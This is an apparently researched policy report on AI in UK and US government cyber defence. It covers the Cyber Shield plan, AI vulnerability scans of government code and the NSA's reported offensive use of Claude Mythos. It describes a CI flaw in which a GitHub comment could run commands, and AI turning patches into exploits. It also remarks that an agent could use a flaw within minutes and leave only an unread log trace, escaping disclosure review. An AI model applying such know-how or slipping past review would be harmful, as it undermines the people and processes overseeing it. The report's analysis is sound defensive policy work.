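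In everyday use, then, the owner would decide what an agent may do on its network. But the published plan does not specify who would decide in an emergency if the government wanted every company to block something and one company believed the block would shut down its plant.

### What exists so far

Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan. In July, The Record noted that automated scanning of British networks already existed in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities did not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions would need significant advances in research. It planned to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, where new tools would help soonest, and later move to products that companies could sell widely, but it gave no dates.

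By November the division of labour was clearer. The NCSC would provide the platform and intelligence, while security companies and the open-source community would build and run the defensive agents, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The Department for Culture, Media and Sport would consult on the protocols, standards and data models, which are needed because a hospital's agent can't warn a water company's agent unless both describe an intrusion in the same way. But techUK, which represents many of the companies that would build the agents, was still asking how its members could take part.

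The NCSC's existing Early Warning service is a simpler form of this sharing that sends out warnings and leaves the response to the recipients. techUK reported that enrolment rose by 52% in the year to the 2026 review, and that the service matched and sent out more than 50 million events in twelve months. That is about 137,000 a day, so recipients still have a lot to sort through. The total doesn't show what share of the warnings were correct.

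Cyber Shield has no published results of that kind either. Accounts of it so far describe its functions and partners but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or response time. That is unsurprising at this stage, but the omission would be more serious once the agents were making changes to hospital networks.

### What practitioners object to

Many commenters on Cyber Shield work for security vendors that may hope to win contracts from it. Most of them welcomed the idea, which makes their doubts about the details more notable.

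Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned in Professional Security that a wrong defensive action can disrupt a critical system as badly as an attack. He was especially concerned about hospitals, public services and operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). He saw the best opportunities for AI in triage and early intervention, and wanted strong safeguards around anything that changes a system.

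The NCSC largely agrees. In September it published a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the least risky first. ITPro reported that these are often actions that only advise a person. In the finance officer's case, an agent might write the summary on its own from the start, get permission to cancel her sessions after some months of performing well, and never get permission to disconnect the payroll server.

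Proving that an action is low-risk is hard. For example, an agent might want to close a route into the network that seems unused, but someone might need it once a year to file the annual accounts. Chismon would like research on whether AI can analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use, and whether it can take a program apart to identify every network connection the program could make. The agent could then safely close the rest. The NCSC promised a list of open research problems on AI for cyber defence, and NCSC (2026) has since added an AI chapter to its research problem book, which is probably that list.

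Organisations could adopt Krell's suggestion without waiting for this research. He proposes that they approve certain classes of action in advance, if the actions are low-risk and reversible, each system has a clear owner, and staff have tested how to undo the change. Anything with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. Advance approval seems sensible for cancelling a session, which delays the user by a minute. But reversing an action does not always reverse its consequences. An agent can reconnect a hospital server in seconds, but patients may already have missed their treatment.

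Old equipment is a harder problem to solve. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that most organisations the country relies on have ageing systems and are slow to patch them, so their defences won't really work at machine speed. He also doubted that public bodies could afford to keep running AI on this scale. Around 28% of the government's technology estate is old, according to its Cyber Action Plan, as cited in a techUK notice. ITPro reported that some energy systems were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet, and that older industrial machines may be unable to run modern security software. A blue agent can monitor the traffic around such a machine, but it can't fix a flaw in the machine if no patch exists.

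The NCSC does not claim that Cyber Shield will solve this, and it tells organisations not to delay ordinary security work until the agents arrive. It expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old systems and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. The organisations that most need a national shield may therefore be the last to benefit from it. The NCSC hopes that cheaper AI products will narrow the gap.

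Several critics worry less about the agents than about how organisations handle security. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on all the findings from a national scanner, or whether they would vanish "into the abyss". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, said his firm commonly finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. Many of these are failures of process that an agent looking for technical flaws would miss. The NCSC's own incident figures support Jepson, but a good anomaly detector should help with weak passwords because it can detect when someone uses a stolen one.

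Responsibility is the least settled of these questions. If a blue agent wrongly disconnects a clinic, the blame could fall on the clinic for switching the agent on, the company that built it, or the NCSC for the intelligence that set it off. Ferguson asked for clear accountability for automated decisions. Leaving control with each network's owner partly provides this, because the owner chose the limits. It works less well when the owner is a small water company that can't judge what the agent might do.

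Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, would divide the blame according to what each party controlled and which risks it could have foreseen. He would hold an operator liable for negligence if it gave an agent powerful credentials and little supervision, and a developer liable for foreseeable defects. The government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to techUK. Until it decides, a cautious lawyer might advise a hospital to use the agent only for writing reports.

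### Do defenders need machine speed?

The case for automatic containment depends on attackers moving too quickly for people to stop them. The NCSC says that with AI, work that once took weeks can take minutes, and it expects agents to carry out whole intrusions on their own.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, is sceptical. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), on his MalwareTech blog, he points out that WannaCry already spread between machines and networks by itself. It reached somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers, though it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because of a kill switch. Another piece of malware, Emotet, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied on the victims' behalf.

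Fast, automated attacks are older than language models, and the defences against them were ordinary ones such as patching. Two months before the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. But WannaCry used the same method on every target, while the models in Zero Energy changed their approach when something failed. A single patch would be less likely to stop an attacker like that.

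Zero Energy also suggests how quickly defenders would have to react, since even the fastest run took about five hours. The NCSC's "minutes" refer to parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and finding flaws. A team that investigated good alerts within an hour would have had several chances to intervene, even with a person approving each step. For now, automation probably helps most by getting the right alert to that person. This could change quickly if later models get through such a network in minutes.

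### The American programmes

In the United States, several agencies run the nearest equivalents. CISA's EINSTEIN system has monitored the internet connections of civilian departments since the 2000s, mainly using signatures. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked those signatures against 489 known vulnerabilities in common software and found that they gave some coverage for 29, or about 6%.

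The system also missed the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers hid a backdoor in a legitimate software update and got into several federal departments. No signature existed for the attack because nobody outside the operation knew about it. The private company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020.

Since then, the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI uses has included a CISA tool that looks for unusual patterns in data from the EINSTEIN sensors. The 2016 result is too old to measure how well CISA detects intruders today, but outsiders could judge the newer tools if they had similar figures for them.

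The NSA offers defence contractors a free service that blocks connections to known malicious domains, much like the sixth function of Cyber Shield. It has also offered them automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a company's network with permission, as a red agent would. Cyber Command's closest equivalent is Panoptic Junction, a tool for continuously monitoring military networks for weaknesses and suspicious activity, which Army Cyber Command began testing in 2024. Cyber Command has requested a large increase in AI funding, which may pay for more of this work.

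None of the three agencies seems to have published how many intrusions its AI tools catch or how many false alarms they raise. The agencies may well have classified figures, and they have a reason to keep them secret, since knowing exactly what a detector misses would help an intruder.

American agencies may not be using AI agents very widely yet. Privacy and compliance rules make it hard for them to put AI tools on their systems, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, and even private companies are adopting agents slowly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, told Axios that organisations should stop leaving cyber defence to the IT department and treat it as part of running their operations. Decisions such as whether to take a server offline would then presumably be made by someone who knows what the server is used for.

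## How well does AI find flaws in government software?

Fixing a software flaw before anyone exploits it saves a department from having to catch an intruder later. AI has made it much cheaper to look for such flaws, and in 2026 the British government used frontier models to search its own code. The models found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities. The government has described part of this work in some detail but has published little about how often the models were wrong.

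### From code to patch

Suppose the company behind the document portal wants to find its "../" mistake before an attacker does. It keeps the portal's code in a repository, a shared store that holds the program's files and their earlier versions.

The company would probably start with ordinary scanners, which search code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password in a file or an out-of-date component. Scanners are fast and cheap, and they produce the same results every time. A scanner might flag the line where the portal opens a report, because a user supplies the file name, but it might also flag two hundred similar lines that are safe.

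A language model then reads the code around these lines. It follows the name from the visitor's request through each function that handles it, and finds that none of them removes the dots and slashes. It can also look for mistakes that scanners have no pattern for, such as a page that checks whether a user has logged in but not whether she may see that particular report. For each possible flaw, the model writes down which lines are at fault and what an attacker could do.

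Many of the suspected flaws will not be real, so a second model, or the same one with new instructions, tries to refute them. It might find that another program in front of the portal already rejects any request containing "../", which makes the flaw much less urgent. Two models can share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A better check is to attack a copy of the portal on an isolated machine. If the request returns a dummy password file, the flaw is real. If the attack fails, the flaw may still be real, because the model may have written a poor exploit.

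The company then ranks the confirmed flaws by urgency. A flaw that lets any visitor read passwords is more urgent than one that needs an administrator's login and reveals only the server's version number. Small flaws can also be more serious together. If a page reveals valid user names and the login form allows unlimited guesses, a patient attacker could get into somebody's account.

Finally, a programmer or a model writes the patch and checks that the exploit now fails and ordinary reports still open. A patch that rejected every name with two dots in a row would stop the attack but also block a report called "Budget 2025..26". *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to fix root causes and whole classes of vulnerability instead of making one-off repairs. Here that might mean writing one safe function for opening files and using it throughout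 the portal.

### The British hackathons

Staff from nine British government organisations tried pipelines like this at weekly hackathons. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which organised the hackathons, reports 407 findings and £13,000 spent on tokens after a month.

The teams searched only code that the government had already published. Departments review such code before releasing it, so they could send it to an AI company with little further checking. The results don't show how well AI finds flaws in the government's closed systems, which may interest attackers more.

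Specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped, but each team built its own tools. One team set up six agents in a row, each reading and questioning the previous agent's work. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering that the system had a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false positives.

Another team first ran four ordinary scanners and gave the ranked results to a model as leads. Later stages tried to combine separate findings into paths an attacker could follow, then checked whether the findings were valid. A third group turned the results of an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude, so that different people would examine every repository in the same way.

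The centre concluded that the structure around the model mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models somewhat behind the frontier scanned code about as well as the leaders. When AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. This helps a department with a small budget and some skilled staff, but it also helps skilled attackers who have only an open-weight model.

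### A comment that could run code

The centre gives the most detail about a flaw in a GitHub repository that supports what it calls a key government digital service. GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Strangers can propose changes to public code there, and a proposal can set off automatic jobs that test or install the software. Because a stranger's change might be malicious, GitHub has protections for jobs set off by unknown people.

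In this repository, a comment on a proposal could also start a job, bypassing the protections. The job copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step executed any commands in it. A stranger could therefore run commands on the machine running the job by posting a comment. The attacker could then try to steal the keys available to the job, tamper with proposed changes, approve further jobs or give an outsider the status of a trusted contributor.

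This is probably the flaw that made the news in December. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*, a Reuters story, cited a newspaper report that an outsider might have been able to run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. If it is the same flaw, that description slightly overstates the danger. The code would have run on a machine that handles the service's software, and the attacker would probably have needed further steps to reach the service itself.

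### What £32 buys

The models cost £13,000 for 407 findings, or about £32 each. That is cheap, but it excludes staff time. If an engineer who costs £400 a day spent one day checking and fixing each finding, labour would cost about £163,000, more than twelve times as much as the models.

It's also unclear what the £32 bought, because the centre does not define a "finding". Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that departments already understood and had covered with another safeguard, while others were new to them. The centre does not say how many were new or how many were critical, only that departments fixed all the critical ones.

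No false-positive rate is available. The centre says that agents produced candidate flaws far faster than people could check them, and careful filtering kept the workload manageable. But it doesn't say how many candidates the teams threw away, or how many of the 407 later turned out to be harmless. A department copying the approach would need those numbers to work out how many staff to assign.

No one has published a comparison with ordinary scanners either. The centre says that the models traced vulnerabilities from one service into another, and that traditional scanners can't do this. That is plausible, since such a flaw may consist of two pieces of code that are each harmless alone. But some scanners have rules for the kind of mistake that let a comment run code. The team that ran four scanners first could have shown how much the model added by publishing counts from before and after it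 saw the results.

The number of vulnerabilities found in any software is hard to interpret without knowing how severe they are. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but that their severity was not public. An earlier test with Claude Opus had found 22, of which 14 were highly severe. Mythos therefore found about twelve times as many flaws, but the increase in dangerous ones may have been much smaller.

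### Project Dromos

The larger British total comes from Project Dromos, two pilots led by the Government Cyber Unit. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments, about 2.5 per repository. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department.

The hackathons' 407 findings are probably included in the 1,352, so adding the two figures would count them twice. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited two pilots with finding more than 1,000 vulnerabilities and linked to the account of the hackathons as its evidence, so the hackathons were probably one of the pilots. If so, the other pilot found the remaining 945. It may have been the second phase that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre had planned, with more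 departments and some closed code, but no official account confirms this.

| Account | Findings | Scope | What the government says about repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | 407 | Nine organisations, public code, one month | All critical weaknesses fixed |
| Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026 | More than 1,000 | Two pilots | Pilots "identified and addressed" them |
| Chapman, 2 December 2026 | 1,352 | Two pilots, 548 repositories, 18 departments | All critical weaknesses fixed |

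The official claims about repairs also differ. In October a government press release implied that departments had "addressed" all of the thousand or so flaws, though it also called them "potential" vulnerabilities. In December a government spokesperson said only that departments had fixed the critical ones. Both statements could be true if "addressed" includes deciding that another safeguard made a flaw harmless, but they don't show that all 1,352 flaws are gone.

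The spokesperson added that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. This is reassuring only to the extent that the departments' records would show it. For example, a department that keeps its logs for one year would have no evidence of an intruder who used a flaw two years ago.

The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work to more systems, especially riskier ones that support essential services. That would pay for 750,000 findings at £32 each, far more than departments could handle, so presumably most of the money will go on people, repairs and the harder job of examining closed systems.

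Some experts doubt that a programme like Dromos can keep up with attackers, because it scans intermittently while they search around the clock, according to ITHome's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞*, a Chinese summary of the i newspaper's report. They have a point, because a scan in June can't find a mistake that a programmer makes in July. More frequent scans would be affordable, since repeating the hackathons' £13,000 search every month would cost £156,000 a year in tokens. Finding enough people to check the results each month would be harder.

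### DARPA's contest with planted flaws

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA had planted the flaws, which made it possible to measure how many each system missed. The scoring also penalised inaccurate submissions, so a system could not do well by flagging everything.

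DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, which isn't comparable with Britain's £32 per finding because each task meant examining a piece of software that might contain several flaws or none.

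The results are now dated, because the teams used models from mid-2025 or earlier, when no model could finish AISI's simulated company network. Today's models would probably do much better. However, the totals combine the results of seven systems, so a department that bought only one should have expected it to find fewer flaws.

The contest also showed that software could already write many of the patches. If repairs are slow, most of the difficulty may come after the patch is written.

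### Is repair now the slow part?

In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems "faster than any human team can patch them". Ministers who want support for a new programme have a reason to put things strongly, but the people who ran the hackathons had a similar experience. They had to check candidate flaws by hand, and every confirmed flaw then joined the usual queue for a patch. They warned that AI-written patches could overwhelm the reviewers too.

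When an AI model finds more flaws in an old system that no longer gets patches, it mostly strengthens the case for replacing the system. Such systems have known vulnerabilities, and few people know how to maintain them, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The government estimated that keeping them running took nearly half of the £4.7 billion it spent on IT in 2019.

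A sudden batch of discoveries can also overwhelm modern systems. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Many evidently doubted they could protect their sites in time while keeping them online. The NSA's outage the following month showed that hurrying is also risky.

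A central government service monitors public bodies for vulnerabilities and gets the owners to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the service had helped cut the time to fix the weaknesses it identifies from 50 days to eight. This is a large improvement if the weaknesses were similar before and after. It probably owes a lot to ordinary management, such as telling the right person about a flaw and then checking that they have fixed it.

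A simple calculation shows how much discovery could rise before the benefit disappeared. When the backlog is steady, the number of open flaws equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays open:

open flaws = new flaws per day × average days to fix

If departments learn of 10 flaws a day and take 50 days to fix each one, they have 500 open at any time. If they take eight days, they have 80. But if AI raised the number of discoveries to about 63 a day, the backlog would return to 500, even if departments could handle six times as many repairs and still average eight days for each. The number of flaws found in Firefox rose about twelvefold, from 22 to 271, but results from one program don't predict the increase across the whole government.

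Eight days is still long compared with the hours the NCSC now recommends. The figure also counts only the time after someone has identified a weakness, so one that nobody has noticed can stay open for years without affecting the average.

For example, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, left a working login credential in code it published on GitHub, where anyone could see it for 18 months. The credential gave full access to the organisation's Microsoft 365 files, including employees' private storage. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane found the credential with Claude, and that the inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report. The inspectorate also says that its monitoring detected his activity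 immediately and that no data breach occurred.

Finding the flaw was plainly the slow part in that case. The mistake was not isolated. Nesbitt-Smith scanned 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems, which he called "all daft stuff", in two-thirds of them. The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* already tells programmers never to put passwords or keys in any repository, public or private. Ordinary scanners for leaked credentials might have caught the mistake in that case without AI.

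However, a leaked credential is about the easiest flaw to repair, because an administrator only has to cancel it and issue a new one. Fixing a flaw in the program that calculates pensions takes a programmer who understands the program, tests to check that everyone still gets the right amount, and possibly a night with the service offline. Cases like the inspectorate's are a good reason to scan all public code soon, but they won't make finding flaws the main problem for long, because a scan that costs so little will quickly find most of them.

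Repair now seems to be the bottleneck for code that AI has already searched, if repair includes confirming that a flaw is real. It was the bottleneck for old systems long before AI arrived. Discovery may still be the bottleneck for the closed code that departments have only begun to examine. Some flaws may also be too hard for the models, since neither of the OpenAI models that Irregular tested solved any challenge in its hardest category.

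Computer Weekly reports that the government eventually wants Cyber Shield to take over repairs at machine speed. DARPA's contest suggests that AI can write patches for many flaws. But even if an agency reports a flaw instead of keeping it secret for spying, and a model writes a good patch in minutes, someone still has to decide whether to install it, which could mean restarting a benefits system during the working day.

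## When an agency's AI finds a flaw, is it fixed or used for spying?

Suppose the NSA points an AI model at the document portal and finds the "../" mistake. Forty American departments use the portal, and so does a foreign ministry whose reports the NSA wants to read. Telling the maker would protect the departments but lock the NSA out of the ministry. Keeping quiet would let the NSA read the ministry's reports, but would leave the departments' reports open to any foreign agency that found the same mistake.

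The United States and Britain both had procedures for making this choice before AI models could find serious flaws. They suit a world in which flaws are scarce and skilled people need a long time to find them.

### The American procedure

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration, to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The process was mostly secret until 15 November 2017, when the first Trump White House published its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and favours disclosing them unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them.

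An agency that finds such a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, which tells the other members of the Equities Review Board. They have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree with the agency's proposal. If they can't settle a disagreement, the board decides by majority vote, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board consists of the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury.

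The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how much harm the adversary could do with it. It asks whether the maker could fix the flaw and whether users would install the fix. It weighs these factors against the intelligence the flaw could provide, and asks whether the agency could get that intelligence some other way. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if they learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. Some options fall between disclosure and silence, such as publishing a workaround without describing the flaw. The board reviews withheld flaws every year.

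Some flaws don't go through this review. A badly configured system doesn't count as a vulnerability, and neither does a product that never had any security. Flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly are also exempt. The most important exemption covers agreements with partners and sensitive operations, and its details are in a classified annex. In 2016, under an earlier version of the process, the FBI paid a contractor to get into an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The bureau said it had nothing to submit for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details.

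AI agents could create a similar gap. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. If an agent finds a flaw, uses it and moves on within minutes, the only trace may be a few lines in a log that nobody reads. It's unclear whether the government would then have obtained knowledge of the flaw.

Outsiders can't check how strongly the process favours disclosure. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the rest could have included the most dangerous ones. According to the first official annual count, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which they had considered in earlier years, but the count did not include how many they kept secret.

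The British hackathons produced about ten times that many findings in a month. Many were minor, but the comparison suggests how easily AI could overload a committee. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI will discover so many flaws. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Healey also note that the NSA's hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to report them, so an agency's attackers don't always argue for secrecy.

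Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse, takes voluntary reports of flaws from AI developers and infrastructure companies. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and coordinates disclosure, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a company might reasonably want a promise that the agency's hackers won't use its report before a patch is ready.

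### The British procedure

In 2018 GCHQ acknowledged that it keeps some flaws secret and published its Equities Process. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a clear and overriding national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees how the intelligence agencies use their powers.

The Equities Technical Panel, made up of specialists from across the intelligence community, considers a flaw first. The Equity Board, which can include other departments, considers the flaw next. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive sits above the board. Officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears. The process excludes some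 flaws, including those in software that its maker no longer supports and those that an allied government has already considered.

In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two reasons for keeping a flaw secret. One is an overriding intelligence need. The other is that disclosure could make the product's users less safe, for example if the maker can't fix the flaw but an attacker who hears of it can use it.

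The NCSC chairs the British process, which formally gives defenders more control than they have in the American one, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. The American board, by contrast, has permanent members from Commerce and the Treasury. Britain's main outside check is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose oversight of the process has had a legal basis since December 2022.

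### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. An attacker could take full control of a vulnerable computer by sending it malformed messages, without needing a password or getting the owner to click on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

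A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. After learning of the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea released the WannaCry ransomware, which used EternalBlue to spread. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office, and an official estimate put cancelled appointments at about 19,000.

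The White House published its charter that November, amid concern that the government was hoarding exploits and had lost control of some, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

In this case the danger came from theft. The Shadow Brokers had the finished exploit, so they didn't need to rediscover the flaw. A committee that looked only at the chance of rediscovery would have missed this risk. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had about five years to install the patch instead of two months. Some would probably still have been vulnerable in 2017, but surely fewer than there were.

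### Who has had Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. About 40 organisations had access to the model at the time, and Anthropic had named only 12 of them. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

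CISA did not have the model that spring. Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* on 11 June that officials were considering letting CISA use it to scan federal networks. Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had had access for about a week, so the agency may already have had Mythos when the first story appeared. It still had no clear guidance from the White House.

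Three sources told Reuters that by July CISA was using Mythos to search government code (*US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, NDTV). Two of them said it had found many vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how severe they were.

| Body | Mythos access in spring 2026 | Latest public account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | August: "experimental" use on American and foreign networks | Unnamed officials |
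| CISA | No | July: searching government code | Unnamed sources |
| CAISI | Yes | No later account of its access | Axios, without a named source |
| AISI | Yes | Published its test results | On the record |
| Cyber Command | Not public | Says its operators are well equipped, without naming a model | On the record |

The NSA therefore had the model about two months before CISA. This doesn't prove that the government put spying first, because the NSA also defends networks. But during those two months the NSA, which can use secret flaws for spying, could search for them with Mythos, while CISA, which is responsible for civilian networks, could not.

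### What the NSA does with it

The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA, and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) adds that the engineers help the agency use and customise the model. The Financial Times's unnamed sources didn't know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations, but they expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

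Some later accounts went further. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds "against China and Iran", but the article mentions those countries only as possible targets. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) was more careful and called the use of Mythos in offensive missions unconfirmed. Both articles retell the Financial Times report, so neither is independent evidence for it.

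In an August New York Times report, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), officials said the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. They said it was using the model to test the military's own defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. One official, who had recently left the government, said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". These officials were anonymous too, and any who wanted the NSA to keep Mythos had a reason to emphasise its value.

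Together, the two newspapers' reports make it fairly likely that the NSA has used Mythos to prepare for attacks, but neither describes a foreign network that the model broke into. It's unclear whether the NSA has since ended the experiment or made it routine.

There is slightly more detail on the defensive side. An American official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on their own classified systems and that it had found flaws within hours (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws. This account fits the weaker reading of Senator Warner's claim, though it comes from one unnamed person.

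### Cyber Command's several models

Cyber Command has been more open about its plans. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, says it is building systems that let operators switch between models from any company or country, even "an open-source made-in-China model" (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

A dispute with a company can interrupt the command's access to that company's model. An open-weight model would keep running even if its maker objected to an operation, and the command could use it without sending the maker any data. But a Chinese model could contain a backdoor. Before switching, the command would also have to test each model with its own tools, because a model that performs well in one set-up may fail in another.

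Novotny ruled out attacks with no human oversight and said existing military rules cover the risk to hospitals and schools. He said the command would check that a model was following those rules, but he didn't explain how.

### Does attacking make defenders better?

Some kinds of attack clearly help defenders, as the Mythos tests on classified networks did. NSA officials told the New York Times that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the model. But this doesn't justify keeping flaws secret, because an agency can build an exploit, learn from it and report the flaw the same day.

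Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the American charter, had a better argument for keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as wanting to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". For example, if the NSA used a flaw to break into a foreign hacking group's network, it might read the group's list of targets and warn them, which could protect more people than one patch. But agencies keep such successes secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the harm that secret flaws cause.

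Levy argued that defenders benefit from working alongside spies. If the NCSC left GCHQ, he said, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reports that he called disclosing everything "naïve". His point about the NCSC is a persuasive reason to put defenders on the committee, but the committee can't use it to decide which flaws to keep secret.

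AI has strengthened one argument for keeping flaws secret, which is that releasing a patch can show attackers how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The security researcher Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This used to take experienced people days. Anyone who is slow to install a patch is therefore in danger almost as soon as it is released. But secrecy protects them only until someone else finds the flaw.

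### Does AI make hoarding pointless?

Before AI models could search code well, researchers disagreed about how often two people find the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) notes that earlier studies put the rate at 1% to 9%, that a later one found a higher rate, and that the rate differs by type of flaw.

In 2017, RAND examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied reported flaws in browsers and other software and estimated 15% to 20%. The difference may partly reflect the samples, since flaws good enough for a private collection of exploits are probably harder to find.

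If outsiders discover a share r of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after t years is:

(1 − r)^t

The first two rates in the table come from the 2017 studies, using the top of the second range. The others are hypothetical rates that AI might cause.

| Yearly rediscovery | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years | Time until outsiders know half |
|---|---|---|---|
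| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | about 12 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | about 3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 1 year |
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | about 4 months |

A stock of secret flaws lasts a long time at RAND's rate, but most of it would be gone before the first annual review if the rate were 90% a year.

There is striking but anecdotal evidence that AI has made it more common for people to find the same flaw independently. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. Shortly afterwards another researcher agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days so that suppliers could prepare patches, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

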